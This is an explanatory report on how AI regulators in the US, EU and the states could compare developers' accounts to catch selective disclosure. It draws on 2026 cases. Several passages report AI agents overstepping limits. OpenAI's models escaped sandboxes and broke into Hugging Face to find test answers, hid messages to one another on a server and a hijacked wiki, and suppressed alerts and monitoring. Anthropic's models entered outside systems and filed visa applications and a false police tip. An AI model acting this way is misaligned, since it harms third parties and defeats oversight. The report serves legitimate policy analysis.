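# Information sharing between regulators as a check on selective disclosure by AI developers

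## Who oversees an AI developer, and what is each overseer told?

Information sharing between regulators means that public bodies supervising the same company tell each other what it has told them. Drug agencies, aviation authorities and bank supervisors have long done this, partly to save work and partly to check whether a firm has told each of them the same thing. The practice is now relevant to frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models. By December 2026, a developer based in the United States was dealing with roughly ten official bodies on safety, in Washington, several state capitals, London and Brussels. Some can fine the developer, while others can only make requests. Few of them receive the same documents, and none receives everything.

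An *overseer* is any official body that receives safety information from a developer. A *regulator* is an overseer with legal power to demand information or impose penalties. An *AI institute* is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually by agreement with developers and without enforcement powers. A *cross-check* is a comparison of what a developer told different overseers, to find contradictions and gaps.

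### What selective disclosure is

Selective disclosure means giving an overseer true but incomplete information, or giving different overseers different parts so that none can see the whole. In an invented example, a model escapes its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to hold it, during a test in March and reaches the internet. In June it escapes again and copies files from another company's server. The developer truthfully tells a testing institute that the June test had a faulty network setting, and tells a foreign regulator about the copied files and the repair. It tells neither about the March escape. A line-by-line check would find nothing false in either account, but an official who knew of both escapes would suspect a pattern and ask harder questions.

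Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to make a materially false statement to the US federal government, whether or not under oath. A single overseer can sometimes catch a lie by checking it against logs or its own test results, but selective disclosure can consist entirely of true statements, leaving no lie to catch.

Not every omission counts as selective disclosure. A developer breaks no rule by keeping quiet about an event if it has no duty to report it and nobody has asked. In the US securities case *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving something out does not by itself breach the main rule against false and misleading statements to investors; the omission must make something the company did say misleading. The opinion contrasted a child who never mentions eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. The developer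 in the invented case is close to the second child. A developer that splits a story between several bodies is harder to classify, because no single body may have heard a half-truth.

A developer's accounts to two overseers can also differ because the overseers asked different questions. An intelligence agency wants to know how well a model can attack computers, while a securities regulator wants to know what could hurt investors. Full and honest answers to these questions would have little in common, so a mismatch is at first only a reason to ask further questions. A mismatch also doesn't reliably show intent, since separate teams working to separate deadlines can leave the same gaps as a plan to hide something.

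### The federal government

The US government's specialist testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, and it cannot demand a model or penalise a refusal. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, the center has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. The story adds that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)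 reported a plan to transfer three of its senior officials there. If that arrangement holds, it will be hard to separate what developers tell the testers from what they tell the White House.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on AI and security, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), creates a second federal channel. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It directs them to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with the NSA's director deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also directs them to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other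 trusted partners. That access is subject to confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. A separate clearinghouse under the Treasury, also voluntary for companies, collects and ranks software vulnerabilities.

The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked the president to publish the framework's terms, which were still not public. Without them, outsiders could not tell what a developer hands over or which agencies see it.

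The Super Intelligence Force, a newer and more assertive overseer, is an interagency group that Trump announced in early October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members. Its first act came after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department. The group announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the move a rare attempt by this administration to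 exert more power over the developers.

The demand seems to have little legal basis. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the group's first formal meeting, on 15 October. They adopted a charter and began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to decide how government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is building the system through which developers will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). By mid-November the group had softened its tone and urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for twelve months for companies that report incidents, according to Emergent's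 *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news page and so a weaker source than the others.

The fullest federal guidance on what a developer should report is in voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the parent body of CAISI), the NSA and CISA published the day after that meeting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains their central term, "control incident", which occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The term includes incidents that harm nobody outside the company but excludes attacks in which an outsider steers the model. The practices also define a control near-miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but created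 a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and they open channels for reporting both to the three agencies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI chief executives signed on 29 September 2026, adds auditors to the overseers of AI developers. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary and set no date for an auditor to finish. None of the five deadlines covers giving an audit to the government, so the accord may produce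 a good record of each company's safety work that no overseer has a right to read.

The Justice Department is responsible for most punishment at the federal level. In a memo of 3 December 2026, it promised to prosecute AI misconduct under existing law but disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors can subpoena documents only once they have a case to investigate, and they receive no routine safety reports.

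### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the only clear incident-reporting duties written for frontier AI are in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, came first, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that under SB 53 lawmakers trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and give public bodies some means of verifying the result. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model and take effect at the start of 2027.

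The duty in each law turns on the phrase "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define it identically, in four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage;
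- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it has several conditions that a developer may be unable to judge until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to help establish whether such conditions are met. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met them.

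The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California allows 15 days from discovery of an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California's ordinary report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but according to an analysis for the California Assembly, the 24-hour report goes to law enforcement. Two bodies in California could therefore hold separate accounts of the same dangerous event.

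*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Few other overseers receive this information. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to the digest of *SB 53*, so the office does not depend entirely on what companies choose to tell it. Its first annual anonymised and aggregated report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

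### London and Brussels

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much the same legal status as CAISI but far more money. US developers give it models to test, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements. It cannot fine them or compel them to answer its questions.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the strongest of the specialist overseers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the office. For models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that signed the Act's Code of Practice also send the office a report on the risks and safeguards of each such model.

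The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions under Article 55 for providers of the riskiest models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The commissioner Henna Virkkunen, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The office had already judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about the summer's incidents insufficient.

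Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include answering a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The AI Office can therefore punish an answer that is true but partial, which the state reporting laws, with their minimal forms, barely provide for. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, all of which bring in facts the developer did not select.

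The Act's duties apply to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, though, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the summer's cases raise the question of whether the law covers models that escape during testing. Fischer and Presta also question the scope of the term "serious incident", which arguably requires death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission interprets the term to include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

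### Sector regulators

Several older regulators learn about an AI developer only when its activities happen to fall under their rules. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that suffers a personal-data breach must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If a model breaks into someone else's server, that duty usually falls on the organisation whose data the model reached, so the authority hears from the victim rather than the developer. The duty also covers only a minority of the reported attacks by AI agents, since most exposed no personal data.

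The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise deals with the manufacturer of a medical device. A developer whose model is built into another firm's diagnostic product is usually only a supplier, and the device maker files the report when a patient is harmed.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is about to become a more important overseer of AI developers. Anthropic filed a registration statement for a stock offering in October 2026, and such a statement must describe the risks that would matter to an investor. Publicly traded companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. These filings are public, so every other overseer can read them without asking permission.

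| Overseer | What it receives | By what right | When | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Model access for testing | Voluntary agreement | As agreed | No |
| NSA, CISA, Treasury | Early access to the most cyber-capable models; software flaws; with NIST, notices of control incidents and near-misses | Voluntary, under Executive Order 14409 and the October 2026 practices | Access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not under these arrangements |
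| Super Intelligence Force | Notices of incidents | Its own demand of October 2026 | Immediately | No penalty named |
| UK AISI | Model access for testing | Voluntary agreement | As agreed | No |
| EU AI Office | Documentation, model reports, serious incidents, answers to requests | AI Act | Incidents without undue delay | Yes, by fine |
| California | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | SB 53 | 15 days or 24 hours; summaries about every three months | Yes, by civil penalty |
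| New York, Illinois | Critical safety incidents | RAISE Act; SB 315 | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 | Yes, under state law |
| EU data protection authorities | Personal-data breaches, often from the victim | GDPR | 72 hours | Yes, by fine |
| FDA | Device-related harm, usually from the device maker | Medical-device law | Usually 30 days | Yes |
| SEC | Registration statements, material incidents | Securities law | Before an offering; four business days | Yes |

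### Where the duties overlap

The overlap is greatest for the worst events. Suppose that in 2027 a developer loses control of a model on sale in Europe and someone is injured. New York and Illinois should each receive a report within three days, and California within fifteen days, possibly sooner. The AI Office should receive one without undue delay, and the Super Intelligence Force expects one immediately. Since the three states use the same definition, their reports should describe the event in the same terms. Comparing them may still reveal little. Arnold and Llerena observe that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. A report written on the third day will also differ from one written on the fifteenth simply because the developer has learned more.

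Reporting requirements barely overlap for a breakout that injures nobody. Such a breakout clearly meets the federal definition of a control incident, but reporting under that definition is voluntary. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials considered the event below their reporting threshold, while OpenAI did notify the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. If California and the EU had then compared records, only the EU would have had an official report.

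Some information goes to only one kind of overseer. The NSA's classified assessments of cyber capability stay with the agencies that produce them unless those agencies choose to share them, and developers' answers to the AI Office's requests go to Brussels. Summaries of internal-use risk go to state offices, and Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what those offices may pass on. That restriction matters because companies often use their strongest models internally for some time before anyone else can use them. The AI Office has the best tools for punishing an incomplete answer, but its claim to oversee these internal models is its weakest. Cal OES has a firm claim to information about them, but receives it in a summary that the developer writes.

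California's law could narrow the overlap further, because it lets Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if a suitable one appears. A developer that used this option would file one report instead of two.

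## Have AI developers given different overseers different accounts?

No public case shows an AI developer giving two overseers contradictory accounts. The record for 2026 does show developers giving partial or late accounts and staying silent where no law required them to speak. But most reports to overseers are confidential, so two could contradict each other without anyone outside government noticing. Outsiders learn of these reports from press statements, legislators' letters and the companies' own publications.

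Four terms help to grade the cases. A *contradiction* is a pair of statements that cannot both be true. An *omission* leaves out a fact the recipient needed to understand the rest. A *delay* means a complete account arrived later than it could have. A *lawful silence* means the developer told nothing to a body that had no right to a report and had not asked for one.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers.

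Hugging Face made the first announcement on 16 July, when it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they told Hugging Face that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and added to it on 28 and 29 July. OpenAI took about a day to tell the victim and the public after making the connection.

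OpenAI had received warnings long before that. According to its technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages on a shared software server and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests the next day. The break-in at Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July.

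The July posts omitted these warnings, and OpenAI corrected the omission five weeks later. In its defence, OpenAI called the July findings preliminary and promised a technical report. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. That explanation is weaker for the events of 5 July, because OpenAI's incident responders had handled them.

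Different bodies heard different amounts:

| Recipient | When | What OpenAI told it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 17 July; 20 July | A customer's enquiry; then the probable link to OpenAI's models | OpenAI's responsibility, until 20 July |
| The public | 21, 28 and 29 July; 26 August | The breach and its cause; then a technical history | The warnings of May to early July, until 26 August |
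| METR and Redwood Research (independent evaluators) | Working with OpenAI by 29 July | Records of model behaviour from 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI's own decisions and safeguards, by agreement |
| California's emergency office (Cal OES) | No report required | No official report | The whole event, apart from what was public |
| US federal agencies | By late July | Unspecified communications | Which agencies, and what they heard |
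| EU AI Office | Date not public | A notification; later, documents and answers | The contents, which are confidential |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The federal entry is based only on this remark, which did not identify an agency.

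OpenAI did not report the breach to California, and the law did not require it to. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. OpenAI then asked the state to widen the law in a way that would have covered the breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

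OpenAI's notification to the EU may have been voluntary. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. If he is right, EU officials knew more than California officials only because OpenAI chose to tell them.

A second incident is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing some 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI also filed an incident report with the EU, but the Commission's spokesperson would not give the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI filed the report soon after learning of the wiki, it delayed only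 in telling the public. If it filed after the researchers' findings, it told the AI Office late too. OpenAI had written on 28 July that its review so far had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. That could be true even if OpenAI already knew of the wiki, but it has not made clear whether it did.

The nearest thing to a contradiction in the case was between two companies' accounts, rather than within one company's. The Record noted in July that Hugging Face and OpenAI had described materially different attacks. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face said the attacker had got in through a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report reconciled the two accounts by explaining that the agents had found Hugging Face users' credentials and had also uploaded a rigged dataset. An overseer that compared the two statements in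 July would have found a real mismatch with an innocent explanation, since each company had described the part it could see.

### What METR could examine, and the firing of three researchers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, isn't an official body and so isn't an overseer, but its report on the breach, written with Redwood Research, is the main independent account available to officials and the public. OpenAI limited what the report could cover. Mission Local reported that the investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, said that this left open what OpenAI knew and when.

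These limits produced an omission, but readers could tell where the inquiry stopped because OpenAI had said in July that METR and Redwood would publish the terms of their engagement. OpenAI's own technical report then covered the events of May that fell outside the period the investigators examined. Neither document establishes how managers made their decisions, so an overseer with legal powers would have to ask about that separately.

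The relationship with METR later became the subject of a dispute. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were allegedly dismissed for sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the dismissals involved people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

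The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) covers both positions. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and the researchers warned in the letter that colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further detail.

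No public evidence shows which version is right. A company can have legitimate reasons to control what information leaves it, including the security of its own systems and of those its models attacked. METR published its report in late August, weeks before the firings became known, so the firings are poor evidence that OpenAI distorted that report. They matter more for later inquiries, because outside investigators learn a good deal from talking to staff, and staff who have seen colleagues fired over such contact may say less.

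### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic checked its own tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic told its testing partner and those affected on 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three organisations, and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The post lists the types of organisation Anthropic contacted and mentions no government body among them.

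Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic in a letter of 10 August how many times in the past year one of its models in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had disclosed any of those events to a government body. Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that Anthropic's reply had addressed neither question. The omission was open, because Casar knew which questions had gone unanswered. A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to answer.

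Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said whether the three incidents were the only ones. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth after extending its review from 141,006 test runs to 481 million transcripts, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described. The July count of three was accurate for the test runs Anthropic had searched, but any overseer that took it as the total would have been wrong.

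In his letter, Casar also used one developer's fuller account to ask another a more specific question. OpenAI's August report had revealed that an internal team saw warning signs in late May. Casar cited this when he asked Anthropic again whether anyone there, or at its testing partner, had seen unusual activity before 23 July.

In late September, Anthropic discovered that a model under test had submitted 19 non-immigrant visa applications to the State Department in August and one in May. It told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). It also contacted the Super Intelligence Force at about the same time. Late on 9 October it published a report that confirmed several incidents, including a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.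 The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), reported that the agents had tried to access a range of government websites.

Anthropic told the State Department between one and two weeks after it found the applications. This counts as a modest delay, though the company may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened. Its public report counts as an omission because it left out information the department had received. Anthropic may have had good reasons not to name agencies, including the agencies' own wishes, but the Super Intelligence Force had told it to be fully transparent with the public as well as with those affected.

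The officials' descriptions of the event differed in tone. A State Department official said that the model had used a publicly available form, that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. The Super Intelligence Force described "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". These statements are compatible, since the Force was describing a wider group of incidents, but an outsider comparing them might still suspect that Anthropic had given different accounts.

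In a separate case in April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models beyond their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, which ran for about two weeks of that period without the filters that block dangerous biology answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites a risk report that describes the episode and corrects an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic contained the model's exposure within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the model's weights. The episode shows that a developer's assurance can be wrong without any attempt to mislead. An overseer that had relied on the earlier report would have needed the corrected one.

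### The overseers' demands

By the autumn, several regulators had stopped relying on what the companies volunteered. The EU's AI Office judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests, which suggest what was missing. It asked providers of the most advanced models whether they run them in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

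These are basic questions. If the Commission still had to ask in November how many incidents had occurred, the earlier material had probably not given it a reliable count. That suggests an omission, or an early document that had gone out of date, as Anthropic's figure of three did. It does not show that either company gave the Commission a false answer.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests and the assessment of the replies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the AI Act's exemption for research. Legal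 experts had questioned that interpretation in October.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. A source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that the FTC would also send demands to third-party AI organisations. Those demands would let it compare a developer's records with those of outsiders. The FTC could also compare the developer's internal documents with its advertising, which no safety overseer can do from routine reports.

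Attorneys general from 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI about the breach. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI had publicly described that model as an internal prototype that it never meant to release. Overseers working from second-hand information can introduce discrepancies of their own.

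California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. His office had begun investigating after the breach, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the complaint contrasts OpenAI's safety promises with its later disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta also says the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

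OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office to share information. No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public and its users, so proving his case would not establish that the company gave California and another overseer different accounts. The suit is also consistent with Cal OES's position in August, because the emergency office was applying a narrow reporting duty and the attorney general is relying on a broader claim of public nuisance.

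### Published promises

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, once a model reached high capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as having reached that level, and the Midas Project argued that the company had released it without the required safeguards.

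OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It did not think the model had shown that ability. The dispute was about how to read one clause, and both sides were working from documents OpenAI had published. The complaint therefore provides no evidence that OpenAI gave different overseers different accounts, but it does show that an outsider can find a possible breach by comparing two of a developer's own documents.

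In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. One of the eight was to share information about risks with governments and other companies. The researchers scored the companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On the commitment to secure model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero.

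The scores are poor evidence of whether developers have told different governments different things, because they depend on public information. A company that briefed a government privately and never mentioned it could score nothing, while one that publicized a thin briefing could score well. The rubric also measures only whether a company shares information, not whether it shares the same information with each government.

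The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades leading AI companies on safety, includes incident reporting and government notifications among its indicators, with the EU's Code of Practice as a reference point. Companies that signed the Code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must include a timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. OpenAI's August report contained most of this, but it became public more than five weeks after the first announcement.

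Scorecards cannot include incidents that companies have not disclosed, and KQED observed in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could tell how often incidents had gone undisclosed. Meta reported its own breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it reviewed its test records, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed them either.

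## How can comparing accounts expose a partial one?

Comparing accounts can expose a partial one in three ways. Two of the developer's statements may contradict each other. One overseer may hold a document that the developer was also required to send to another but never did. Or a statement may conflict with a measurement that someone else made. Officials can use any of these to decide where to ask harder questions, but they will miss all three unless they have prepared for the comparison.

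### The three signals

Regulators can detect *conflicting statements* only if their questions overlap. For example, if two regulators both ask a developer how many times since January a model has acted outside its container, they can check whether the answers match. A few identical questions from every regulator would probably expose more than a long list of different ones.

Answers to the same question can still differ for innocent reasons. A developer may use a code name, a product name and several version numbers for closely related models. Without a common name for each version, overseers will compare statements about different versions. They also need the date of each answer, because a count of incidents can rise as the developer searches more records, as Anthropic's did.

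Regulators can find a *missing filing* by comparing lists of the documents each has received. If the EU's AI Office had an incident report dated 4 March about a model that injured someone, and New York, whose law also covers the event, had nothing, the two offices could discover this by exchanging indexes that give the type, date and model version of each document. An index reveals much less than the documents do, although even the existence of an incident report can be sensitive. This method catches omissions that comparing statements would miss, because a missing filing doesn't contradict anything. It only works if the person reading the lists knows what the developer had to file with each regulator, which requires knowing several laws.

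A *contrary measurement* requires only one statement from the developer, plus evidence that the developer did not produce or select. For an AI company, the evidence could be a test by an AI institute, the server logs of a firm whose systems a model entered, or work by outsiders, such as the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German-language wiki. The measurement has to cover the same version of the model under known conditions, because a model with its safeguards switched off will behave differently from the one the developer described.

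Looking for each signal also has to be someone's job, because regulators can hold the relevant documents for years without anyone comparing them.

### How often can comparison succeed?

A little arithmetic gives an idea of the odds. Take an adverse fact, one that a firm would prefer not to advertise, and suppose that each of *k* overseers independently receives it with probability *p*. Comparing files can reveal that the firm told some bodies and not others only if at least one overseer has the fact and at least one lacks it. All of them have it with probability pᵏ, and none has it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that the fact is split between them is therefore

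1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

For three overseers, the possibilities work out as follows.

| Chance that each overseer receives the fact | Nobody has it | Some have it | All have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.729 |

The chance of a split is the same at 0.1 as at 0.9. Comparing accounts reveals little at 0.9 because usually every overseer already knows, and little at 0.1 because usually none of them do. Adding overseers helps at 0.1, where the chance of a split rises to about 0.65 with ten of them.

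Regulators still have to discover a split fact. Suppose they share their files half the time, and that when they do, someone notices the discrepancy four times in ten. In the favourable case, the chance of detection is then 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.15. At 0.1, it is about 0.05. These values are illustrative, but because the factors multiply, a new law permitting sharing would achieve nothing if nobody read the files. The rates of sharing and noticing are also unlikely to stay fixed. Officials will notice a contradiction more easily than an absence. And if they share only when one of them already suspects something, they will share least often when the firm has hidden its omission well.

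The weakest assumption is independence. One legal team often drafts all of a firm's answers, and if it leaves a fact out of one, it will probably leave it out of the others. If the firm gives every overseer the same account in four cases out of five, and discloses facts independently only in the fifth, the 0.15 falls to 0.03. If it withholds the fact from every overseer, *p* is zero and the formula gives zero, however many overseers compare accounts and however carefully they do it. A firm that expects its overseers to compare notes also has more reason to keep its accounts uniform.

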